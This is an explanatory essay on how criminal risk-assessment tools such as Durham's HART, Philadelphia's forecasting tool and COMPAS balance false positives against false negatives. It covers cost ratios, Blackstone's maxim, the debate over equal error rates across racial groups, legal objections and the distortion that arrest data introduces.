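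Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on all 14,882 of the force's custody events from 2013. Barnes supervised the study, a master's thesis, so it was not an independent evaluation, but its data had not been used to build the tool. HART uses the same three categories and two-year forecast period as the Philadelphia tool. Its serious offences include murder, wounding, robbery, sexual offences and firearms offences.

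The force chose to have more "cautious" errors, which put someone in too high a category, than "dangerous" ones, which put someone in too low a category. The table shows the share of all 2013 custody events with each combination of forecast and outcome.

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
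| Moderate Risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low Risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

Cautious errors made up 25.8 per cent of events and dangerous errors 11.4 per cent, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The ratio had been 1.9 to 1 in the data used to build HART, so Urwin concluded that the tool had become more cautious. But the ratio of false positives to false negatives for the High Risk label fell from 2.8 to 2.2, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct. HART put more people in too high a category overall, but it also missed a much larger share of serious offenders, 47 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the data used to build it.

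Urwin concentrated on the error the force most wanted to avoid, a serious offence by someone with a Low Risk forecast. Such an offence followed 2.4 per cent of Low Risk forecasts, and Urwin wrote that the force could be 98 per cent sure of avoiding this error if officers followed the tool. But there were only 108 such cases, while a serious offence followed about 726 Moderate Risk forecasts. That was almost 10 per cent of Moderate Risk forecasts, not far below the 12 per cent rate of serious offending among everyone arrested.

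The errors in the Moderate group matter because the forecast affected who could avoid prosecution. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, suspects with a Moderate Risk forecast could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it, but those with a High Risk forecast could not. The people whom the force might divert from prosecution, and who might then commit a serious crime, were therefore mainly in the Moderate group, which Urwin's 98 per cent leaves out.

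A wrongful High Risk label could do more harm than Urwin's thesis suggests. The thesis describes the harm as intensive police attention for the suspect and an inefficient use of police resources, but someone who would otherwise have qualified for Checkpoint could also face prosecution and a criminal record. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, lists the deliberate overestimation of risk among HART's flaws, while Urwin presents it as the reason to use a random forest. Their disagreement is about how much harm a wrongful High Risk label does, since both accept that the tool overestimates risk by design.

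The cost of a miss is uncertain too. Urwin examined three of the 108 cases in which a serious offence followed a Low Risk forecast. In two of them, one an arrest for rape and the other for sexual offences against a child, the police took no further action. In the third, a court acquitted the suspect of arson and grievous bodily harm. Some of these people may have been guilty, but none was convicted, even though the force considered this kind of error its worst. In one of the three cases, the Low Risk category had won by only two votes out of 509.

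Between 2016 and 2021 the force used HART on about 12,200 people, and about 15 per cent of the assessments were High Risk. HART has three categories, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, and Fair Trials uses the wrong comparison when it criticises a later accuracy figure of 53.8 per cent as no better than flipping a coin. A more demanding test is to give everyone the most common label, which would have been right for 48 per cent of Durham's 2013 events.

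Even that test is of little use for judging a tool designed to make some errors more often than others. In Philadelphia's 2001 cases, labelling everybody Low Risk would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and the department's tool was right 58 per cent of the time. The department accepted the lower figure because every error from labelling everybody Low Risk would have been dangerous. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was slightly more accurate overall than custody officers, but that doesn't settle whether it was better at avoiding the errors that the force cared about.

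Durham stopped using HART in 2021. The force said it took too many resources to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements.

### Starting from the harm itself

Neither Philadelphia's ratio nor Durham's was based on measurements of the harm each error does to the people affected. An agency that wanted to measure this would have to put a wrongly flagged person's losses and a victim's losses on one scale. It could express both in money, or it could ask people how much time in jail would be as bad for them as being the victim of a particular crime.

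The answer then depends heavily on the length of detention. Suppose most people regard a month in jail as about as bad as being robbed. Holding someone for a week does roughly a quarter as much harm as a robbery, so a judge could justify it if the person had more than a 25 per cent chance of committing one in that week. Holding someone for three months does as much harm as three robberies, so releasing them would do less harm even if they were certain to commit one robbery. A cost ratio for detention is therefore incomplete unless it states how long the detention lasts.

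Detention may also do harm that continues after release. Someone held for several weeks can lose a job, or plead guilty to go home. If these effects make later crime more likely, they reduce the benefit of detention as well as adding to its cost. Suppose a county detains 100 people, 40 of whom would otherwise have committed one offence each before trial, and the disruption causes 10 later offences. The county has prevented a net 30 offences rather than 40, so each one must be a third more serious to justify the same detentions.

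The seriousness of the crime matters just as much. Survey respondents who are asked only whether it is worse to release a dangerous person or to detain a harmless one have to imagine the crime and the length of detention. Two people who agree about every particular case could therefore give opposite answers.

### Does Blackstone's ratio apply to forecasts?

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a statement about costs, this makes a false positive ten times as costly as a false negative, which gives an R of 0.1. The Philadelphia department's leaders first gave the opposite weighting, an R of 10, which is a hundred times as high.

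Part of the difference comes from the penalty. Blackstone was writing about criminal conviction, and the department about more frequent meetings with a probation officer. It would be odd to demand the same certainty for both. A ratio of 0.1 requires a 91 per cent threshold, and none of the groups these tools identify comes close to it. Serious offences followed 34 per cent of Durham's High Risk forecasts and 21 per cent of Philadelphia's in the test data.

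Missing a future offender also differs from acquitting a guilty defendant. A conviction can't undo the crime being tried, although it may prevent others. When a risk tool misses someone who will reoffend, that person goes on to harm a new victim, whom a correct forecast might have protected. This is a good reason to give false negatives more weight in forecasting than in a verdict on past conduct.

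However, someone correctly convicted has already committed the offence, while someone correctly flagged by a tool has not yet committed the predicted one. Fair Trials argues that punishing people for predicted behaviour is incompatible with the presumption of innocence. If that is right, lowering R would not resolve the objection, because R compares wrongful flags with misses and the objection also applies to people who would have offended.

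The argument is most convincing when a flag leads to jail, since detention takes away the same liberty as a prison sentence. It is much weaker when a flag leads only to an extra telephone call. Durham's tool falls somewhere in between. A High Risk label could expose a suspect to prosecution, but prosecutors would still have to prove the original offence.

### Why the ratios disagree

The figures differ partly because they answer different questions.

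| Origin | Figure | What a miss means | What a wrongful flag can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia leaders' first answer | Cost ratio of 10 | Serious charge within two years | Closer supervision |
| Philadelphia's final tool | 2.6 false positives per false negative | Serious charge within two years | Closer supervision |
| Durham's tool, as built | 2.8 false positives per false negative | Serious offence within two years | Prosecution instead of diversion |
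| Blackstone's maxim, read as a cost ratio | Cost ratio of 0.1 | A guilty person goes free | Conviction of an innocent person |

Even within one tool, the ratio depends on the outcome being predicted. Both forests also predict who will commit no offence at all, and label those people Low Risk. When built, the Philadelphia tool made 1.9 false positives per false negative in predicting any offence, and 2.6 in predicting serious offences. For the Durham tool, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.8. These are again ratios of errors, so they can't give the exact costs, but they fit the agencies' stated wish to avoid missing serious crimes above all.

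The response to a flag can matter even more, because it can turn a cost into a benefit. Chouldechova notes that the federal courts use a risk tool to target efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring a person help. If the help is voluntary and useful, someone flagged by mistake loses little or nothing, and the main costs of a false positive are the money spent and the place another person could have had. In Durham, by contrast, a High Risk label shut people out of the programme that might have helped them.

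The ratio also depends on whose losses the agency counts, even when the outcome and the response are the same. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive as, to a certain degree, an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. For the person on probation, High Risk supervision also means stricter reporting requirements and more rules, with possible sanctions for breaking them. If that burden were as large as the cost in officers' time, counting it would double the cost of a false positive and reduce a ratio of 10 to 5.

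An agency is also more likely to hear about false negatives than false positives. After the Philadelphia tool went into use, officers often asked how a particular person could be Low Risk, pointing to an old conviction in another county. The department responded by running extra record checks on Low Risk people and moving those with a history of sexual offending up to Moderate Risk. Someone who completes two years of High Risk supervision without a serious charge prompts no such question, because the record looks the same whether the forecast was wrong or the supervision worked.

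## Whether error rates should be equal across racial groups

Broward County could have nearly closed the gap that ProPublica reported if it had used a different cut-off for each race, for example by flagging white defendants who scored 5 or more but Black defendants only if they scored 7 or more. The appendix tables in Northpointe's 2016 report give the approximate results for these cut-offs.

| | White, cut-off 5 | Black, cut-off 5 | Black, cut-off 7 |
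|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 63% | 68% |
| Reoffending among people labelled low risk | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Implied cost ratio | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 | about 0.7 |

Changing the cut-off for one group makes both error rates about equal across groups, because COMPAS separates reoffenders from other people about equally well in each. As the impossibility results imply, reoffending rates among people with the same label then differ more between groups, and Black people labelled low risk reoffend much more often than others with that label.

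Raising the cut-off for Black defendants to 7 would affect about 760 people who scored 5 or 6. About 360 of them did not reoffend and would no longer be false positives, while about 400 did reoffend and would become false negatives. This reduces the total harm from errors only if a false negative is less than 0.9 times as bad as a false positive (360 ÷ 400). Anyone who weighs the two errors that way would want a higher cut-off for white defendants too.

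Under the two cut-offs, a Black defendant gets the higher-risk label at nearly a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, and a white defendant gets it at only 40 to 48 per cent. Supporters of equal error rates have to justify that difference, while opponents have to justify a single cut-off that makes Black defendants who will not reoffend nearly twice as likely to get the label as white defendants who will not reoffend.

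### The burden on people who will not reoffend

The case for equal error rates starts with defendants who would not reoffend if the court left them alone. Penalizing them because of a risk score harms them without preventing any crime. In Broward, this harm would fall on 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 per cent of the white ones, although both groups behaved the same way during the follow-up period.

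Chouldechova worked out what such a gap means for sentences. Assume that the court gives flagged people the maximum penalty available, t_max, and everyone else the minimum, t_min. A person's expected penalty is then t_min plus the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the chance of a flag. For people who do not reoffend, that chance is their group's false positive rate, so the average penalty for Black defendants exceeds the average for white defendants by

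(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

Among people who do reoffend, the gap is the same range of penalties times the difference between the white and Black false negative rates. If penalties run from 0 to 12 months in jail, then based on Broward's figures, Black defendants serve an average of 2.6 months longer than white defendants among people who did not reoffend, and 2.4 months longer among people who did.

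Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few prior offences and among those facing only a misdemeanour charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before any adjustment, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The adjusted figure is less secure because the regression assumes that age has a straight-line effect, an assumption that Rudin and colleagues questioned.

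The same paper applied approximate Pennsylvania sentencing ranges to the Broward defendants. One hypothetical rule gave the maximum sentence to everyone who scored 5 or more, and another raised the sentence in equal steps as scores rose from 1 to 10. Under both rules, Black defendants would have received longer sentences on average, whether or not they reoffended. The exception was the most serious class of charge, where the sample was small. Using the full score instead of a label would therefore still leave a gap in penalties.

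Chouldechova's formula converts a difference in error rates into extra months of punishment, which is a good reason to take that difference seriously. But the formula holds whatever caused the difference, so it can't show that the cut-off was unfair. It also compares people by whether they later reoffended, which the judge could not have known.

Equal error rates don't guarantee that anyone is better off. Broward County could have equalized false positive rates by lowering the cut-off for white defendants. Every Black defendant would have kept the same label, while more white defendants who never reoffended would have received a higher-risk one. Someone who supports raising the cut-off for Black defendants but not lowering it for white defendants must care about the number of false positives as well as whether the rates are equal.

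### The price of separate cut-offs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure how much requiring equal false positive rates would reduce public safety. They proved that the rule that prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions applies one risk threshold to everybody. If false positive rates must also be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a separate threshold for each race.

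If the threshold is higher for Black defendants, the court jails some white defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds and releases some Black defendants who are more likely to commit a violent crime. Jailing the higher-risk defendants instead would prevent more crime without changing the number of people in jail.

To estimate this loss, they used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward and measured whether each was arrested for a new violent offence within two years. They trained their own model on the information in the file other than race, and it ranked people slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.73. Every rule had to detain 30 per cent of defendants, the share whom COMPAS had scored 5 or more. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

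| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent offence, the figures would be 32 and 14 per cent. Removing that 18-point gap would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 per cent.

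The experiment estimates how much crime would rise if error rates were equalised, but it doesn't settle whether that increase is acceptable. A rise of seven per cent would mean more victims, but some people would accept it to avoid jailing harmless Black defendants at more than twice the rate of harmless white ones. The figure is for a county that jails 30 per cent of defendants, and it comes from a sample that leaves out people who spent much of the two years locked up. It would be lower if flagged defendants were supervised instead of jailed and supervision prevented only some offences, because choosing the wrong people would then matter less.

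A single cut-off also appeals because it holds everyone to the same standard, but whether it does so depends on what information the scores use. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In each race, 20 per cent of defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30 per cent. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants.

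They found no evidence that anyone had designed a real tool this way, but carelessness could have a similar effect. Their own model had a higher AUC than COMPAS, which suggests that COMPAS did not make full use of the available information. A county therefore can't defend a single cut-off just by showing that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate.

Treating equal risks equally sometimes requires different cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and Goel found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that fewer than half of the women in Broward with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A court that wanted to apply the same risk threshold to everyone would therefore need a cut-off about two points higher for women. This argument doesn't support a higher cut-off for Black defendants,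 because 61 per cent of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended, compared with 60 per cent of white defendants.

### What a false positive rate measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that an error rate is a poor test of whether a court treated people fairly. A court's standard is revealed by its decisions about people near the threshold, for whom a slightly stricter or more lenient standard would change the result. But a false positive rate covers everyone in the group who does not reoffend, including people with almost no risk and people far above the threshold. It therefore depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on where the court sets the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality and first encountered it in tests of discrimination by human decision-makers.

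A group's false positive rate can fall even as its treatment gets worse. In one of their examples, prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people, and the new defendants have a low risk of violence and go free before trial. The policy harms Black communities, but it lowers the group's false positive rate by adding harmless people with low scores. In ProPublica's data, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher-risk label. If police brought in another 1,000 Black people who would not reoffend and whom COMPAS labelled low risk, the false positive rate would fall from 45 to 29 per cent without anyone already in the data receiving a better label.

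Making predictions less accurate can also reduce a group's false positive rate. Using violent rearrest and a threshold of 25 per cent, Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. This moved more people below the threshold, including many who would reoffend. The false positive rates of the two races matched once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than guessing. At that point, it was largely chance that determined which Black defendants stayed in jail. An agency that rewarded developers only for equal false positive rates could get a tool like this.

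Both examples show that false positive rates are unreliable for comparing how well a system treats two groups. They don't refute the complaint about the burden on people who will not reoffend, because neither example makes the 805 wrongful flags harmless.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a lenient cut-off can hurt the group it is meant to help. Victims of violence usually know their attacker, so most of the benefit of detaining a dangerous defendant goes to that person's own community. If the harms of detention fall on the same community and are similar for everyone, a single cut-off that balances benefit against harm serves each community best. On this view, the 400 extra missed reoffenders in the example with two cut-offs would count against the change, although most of their new offences were probably not violent.

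In the final version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that rules of this kind typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy does better on every goal. This is a powerful argument against equal error rates as a means to safety or less detention. It has less force for someone who values equal rates in themselves, because no policy can do better on that goal than one that already equalizes the rates.

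### Whether a wrongly flagged defendant has been treated unfairly

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long goes further and denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. One of the paper's examples is a teacher of two classes who gives only As and Bs and sometimes makes mistakes.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
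| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A grade of B is correct 80 per cent of the time in both sections. Filbert, a student in section 2 whose paper deserved an A, gets a B and complains that students who deserved an A in section 2 were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has every right to complain about the mistake but no reason to wish to be in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way there. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has grounds to complain that it is unfair to their own.

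The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how someone is treated relative to other people, from non-comparative ones. In those terms, Filbert still has a non-comparative complaint but no longer has a comparative one.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because four of the ten As in section 2 are undeserved, compared with two of the 20 in section 1. If the teacher uses the same standard in both sections, these figures are possible only if the deserving papers in section 2 tend to look more like B papers than those in section 1. Filbert would gain nothing by moving to section 1 with the same paper. But a student who knew only that their paper deserved an A would prefer to be a typical deserving student in section 1.

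The disagreement about COMPAS has the same structure. The tool doesn't use race, so a Black defendant who scores 8 would get the same score and face the same cut-off if they were white and otherwise identical. But a person who knew only that they would not reoffend would rather be a white defendant in Broward, because white defendants who don't reoffend tend to have lower scores. Long treats the first comparison as the test of a fair procedure. The second shows a real disadvantage, but it comes from whatever gave Black defendants higher scores, which may include biased arrest data.

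In another argument, Long imagines a county that gives cash, rather than jail, to people at high risk of rearrest. A single cut-off would again produce a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, who would receive more of the money. To equalise the rates, the county would have to raise the cut-off for Black defendants and refuse payments to some of them while paying white defendants at the same risk, which few people would call fairer. A supporter of equal rates could reply that the principle applies to harms and not benefits, but that reply depends on what a flag does to people, not only on whether the rates are equal.

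The idea that harmless people should face equal chances of detention probably comes from cases where nothing is uncertain. If 150 people want to go on a caving trip with 120 places, and all of them are known to be short enough, each should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, man or woman. A judge who knew which defendants were harmless would have a similar duty to them, and could meet it by releasing them all. Without that knowledge, the judge can equalise their chances only by treating people with the same apparent risk differently.

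Long still thinks a high false positive rate can matter. If each additional wrongful detention does more harm in a community that already has many, the threshold should be higher. Outsiders may also draw harmful conclusions about a group from the number of its members in jail. In Long's view, these effects are part of the harm of an error, so a large gap between groups is a reason to look for them but doesn't determine the threshold.

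### Fair forecasts with unequal error rates

Hedden, another philosopher, argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair forecast can fail nearly every statistical test of fairness, even when base rates are equal. Hedden reviews eleven such tests and concludes that only calibration might be required for fairness.

In the argument, people in two rooms hold coins with different known chances of landing heads. Someone predicts heads for every coin whose chance is above 50 per cent. Suppose room A has five coins with an 80 per cent chance of heads and 15 with a 40 per cent chance, while room B has 15 with a 60 per cent chance and five with a 20 per cent chance.

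| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected heads among 20 coins | 10 | 10 |
| Forecasts of heads | 5 | 15 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 60% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The forecaster ignores which room a coin is in, uses all the available information, and cannot do better. Nobody in room B has grounds to complain about the forecaster, although people there whose coins land tails are six times as likely to have had a wrong forecast. So unequal error rates aren't always unfair. Hedden accepts that they may still be evidence of a problem with a tool.

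A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contends that the argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. It accepts that not every system has to pass the tests to be fair, but holds that they are still relevant and may even be necessary for some of the most widely used systems.

In Hedden's coin example, the chance of heads is a known physical fact about each coin, whereas a COMPAS score is an estimate from incomplete records selected by the company. Another difference is that a coin flip harms nobody. Hedden is mainly concerned with forecasts and leaves open whether someone might use a fair forecast unfairly. The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because someone would first have to show that the scores are as accurate as the numbers on the coins.

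Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, argues instead that equal error rates and predictive parity can be made compatible by modifying both. A county that adopted the modified measures would still have to decide how to treat a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score 6.

### What the balance of errors reveals

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman is more sympathetic to ProPublica. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that Northpointe's measure concerns how confident a judge should be that a person with a given score will reoffend, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat people. She therefore compares the balance between false positives and false negatives across groups, which might show that a tool treats one group with more caution than another. She considers a difference in this balance a good reason to suspect unfairness, but not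 unfair in itself.

Hellman is right that a belief about risk doesn't by itself settle what to do, but it does once the court has decided how bad each error is. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one race and a 40 per cent risk for the other, a judge who didn't know this would apply different standards to the two races.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), by Richard Berk and four colleagues, defines a related measure called "treatment equality", which requires the *number* of false positives per false negative to be the same in each group. Hellman instead compares the false positive *rate* with the false negative *rate*. Both ratios differ widely between Black and white defendants in Broward.

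| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut-off of 5 for both** | | |
| False positives per false negative | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| Implied cost ratio | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 |
| **Cut-offs of 7 (Black) and 5 (white)** | | |
| False positives per false negative | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 0.51 | 0.49 |
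| Implied cost ratio | about 0.7 | 1.1–1.5 |

In this case, Hellman's measure, the ratio of error rates, is a misleading guide to how the court values errors, whether there is one cut-off or two. With one cut-off, the ratio suggests that Broward was much readier to flag Black defendants wrongly than white ones, although the cut-off implies about the same cost ratio for both groups. If each group had its own cut-off, their ratios would be almost equal, which would suggest even-handed treatment, although the court would be valuing errors differently by race.

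The two rooms of coins are a more extreme example. The false positive rate is one-sixth of the false negative rate in room A and six times the false negative rate in room B, though the forecaster used the same 50 per cent rule in both.

Treatment equality doesn't fit the cost ratios either, and it would require another set of cut-offs. If the cut-off for white defendants is 5, a cut-off of 5 for Black defendants produces too many false positives per false negative and a cut-off of 7 produces too few, so only a cut-off of 6 could come close to matching the white ratio. The error rates would again be unequal with those cut-offs.

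Hellman's more modest claim still holds. If the balance between false positives and false negatives differs across racial groups, the data may be biased or the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice, and the agency should investigate. In Broward, a difference in recorded base rates is enough to produce the imbalance, so the agency should examine why the base rates differ.

### If detention does more harm to one group

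Most critics of equal error rates accept that separate cut-offs could be right if detention does more harm to Black communities. Aziz Huq, a University of Chicago law professor who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the cost of fairness, argued in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that it may. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite this as a possible justification for separate cut-offs. Long also finds it plausible that pretrial detention is systematically worse for Black defendants and their communities.

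If missing a reoffender is equally bad whatever that person's race, the cost ratio implies that a cut-off of 7 for Black defendants and 5 for white defendants is justified only if wrongly flagging a Black defendant is about 1.6 to 2.1 times as bad as wrongly flagging a white one. That figure is not absurd for detention, because a family with no savings may lose its home when a wage-earner spends a month in jail, and a neighbourhood where many people are already in jail may be less able to look after their children. It's hard to see how the harm of an extra telephone call from the sheriff's office could differ so much.

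Crime may also do more damage in a community that is already poor, and many victims of missed reoffenders live near the people who harmed them. If both errors do 1.5 times as much harm in Black communities, the cost ratio stays the same and so does the cut-off. Huq's argument therefore holds only if detention does more harm, relative to the crimes it prevents, in Black communities than elsewhere. People who agree that jail harms Black communities more can still disagree about whether it does so relative to the crimes it prevents.

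Even if Huq's argument succeeds, it doesn't support equal error rates as a goal. The right cut-off for Black defendants might be 6, 7 or 9, depending on the harm, and it would make the error rates match only by coincidence. The argument would also hold if the two groups had identical base rates and error rates.

Race is also a rough guide to how much detention harms a defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a defendant who is the only person caring for her children, whose detention arguably does more harm than that of someone without children. Judges could consider children, a job or a lease directly, for defendants of any race. This would help the people whom jail harms most and avoid treating a wealthy Black defendant as more vulnerable than a poor white one, but it would miss any harm from concentrating detention in particular neighbourhoods. It would also give judges more discretion,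 which can introduce its own bias.

### The legal objection

American law makes race-specific thresholds difficult to adopt, whatever their merits. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to government decisions that explicitly depend on race. The government must show that it needs the racial classification to serve a compelling interest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think separate thresholds would probably trigger this test, because a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one.

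A single cut-off with unequal error rates is much easier to defend legally than separate cut-offs for each racial group. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that constitutional law prohibits discriminatory purpose, and a county that applies one cut-off to everyone can say that it had no such purpose. Other laws cover practices that harm one group without good reason, even unintentionally, but they apply mainly to areas such as housing and employment. The law is therefore more likely to forbid separate cut-offs than to require a county to address the gap in error rates.

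In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel could still cite university admissions as an area where the courts allowed some use of race. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so a county would now find separate cut-offs for each racial group harder to defend.

Hellman argues that the law is less of an obstacle than many designers assume, because using a racial classification doesn't always amount to treating people differently by race. In one example, unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white people than for Black people. A tool that used each person's race could count unstable housing only against white defendants, which would make its forecasts more accurate for both groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it approved separate risk scales for men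 and women because they improved accuracy.

However, using race to estimate risk more accurately is different from setting two standards for the same estimated risk. The arguments from accuracy support only the first, not a county's use of a cut-off of 7 for one racial group and 5 for another.

The legal objection reflects a moral one. Wu and colleagues describe the criticism that any requirement of equal results across groups is "latent affirmative action", since it gives some people an advantage because of their group. A white defendant who scores 6 and goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same score goes home has an understandable complaint. That complaint is weaker if the scores overstate the risk of Black defendants, because the two defendants would then not be equally risky.

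It's also unclear which groups should have equal error rates. According to Long, base rates differ more between men and women than between any races, so equalizing error rates by sex could require cut-offs even further apart than those for race. Wu and colleagues note that combinations of race, religion, education and other characteristics produce hundreds of subgroups. A separate cut-off for each of two races would still leave young Black men and older Black women with very different error rates if their scores differ as much as their ages suggest.

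They propose keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance, such as five percentage points, instead of making them equal. This loses less accuracy than exact equality would. But with a cut-off of 5 for both races, the false negative rates in Broward differ by 20 points, so the county would still need to use race or accept a different score.

### Narrowing the gap without using race

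Corbett-Davies and colleagues list three changes that would reduce the harm from unequal error rates while keeping the same cut-off for every group. A county could collect better information to make fewer errors of both kinds. It could raise the cut-off for everyone, which in Broward would narrow the gap in percentage points but would also miss many more reoffenders. Or it could replace detention with something less harmful, such as supervision in the community.

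Chouldechova's formula shows why the third change can have such a large effect, since a county usually has more control over the range of penalties than over the gap in error rates. If a flag led to 12 months in jail, Broward's 21-point gap in false positive rates would keep Black defendants who would not have reoffended in jail an average of 2.6 months longer than their white counterparts. If a flag led to one extra hour a month of reporting to an officer, the same gap would add about 13 minutes a month.

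## How arrest data and the choice of model change the trade-off

Every error rate so far counts people as reoffenders only if police arrested them again. If police miss more crime in one group than in another, some people recorded as false positives did reoffend, which could distort the choice between false positives and false negatives. Most of the rates also come from a single tool, COMPAS. If a different tool could make fewer errors of both kinds, a county would not have to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

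### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Arrest records miss some people who reoffend and include others who did nothing. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) focus on the first group, whom they call hidden recidivists. The evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for drug crimes. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

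An invented example shows how unequal arrest rates affect the error counts. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend. Police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in A and 60 per cent of those in B, and never arrest an innocent person. A tool labels 480 people in A and 300 in B as higher risk. Within each group, the reoffenders who escape arrest have the same mix of labels as those who are arrested.

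| | Group A, by arrests | Group A, by offences | Group B, by arrests | Group B, by offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 400 | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| False positives | 240 | 180 | 150 | 50 |
| False negatives | 160 | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 63% | 50% | 83% |

If reoffending is measured by arrests, this tool has predictive parity, and its maker could attribute the gap in error rates to the groups' different base rates, 40 and 30 per cent. But the groups actually reoffend at the same rate, so base rates cannot explain the gap. When offences are counted instead of arrests, the gap in false positive rates grows from 19 to 26 points, and a flagged person in group A is much less likely to have reoffended than one in group B. Of the 150 people in group B recorded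 as false positives, 100 had reoffended but were not arrested.

The result depends on which reoffenders escape arrest. If all 200 hidden reoffenders in group B had low-risk labels, that group's actual false positive rate would be 30 per cent and its false negative rate 70 per cent. Unequal arrests can also make a fair tool look unfair to the group that police watch less. Suppose a tool flagged 60 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of other people in both groups. Measured by arrests, its false positive rate would be 27 per cent in A and 31 per cent in B. If an agency adjusted the tool to equalise these recorded rates, it would make the actual rates unequal.

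Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova applied this reasoning to COMPAS by asking what the error rates would be if white defendants in Broward had really reoffended as often as Black defendants. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that the records were right for Black defendants. Under these assumptions, 12 per cent of all white defendants were hidden reoffenders. The data can't show what labels those people had, so each error rate has a range. The ranges below come from applying the researchers' formulas to ProPublica's counts.

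| | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, if 12% were hidden reoffenders | Black defendants, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

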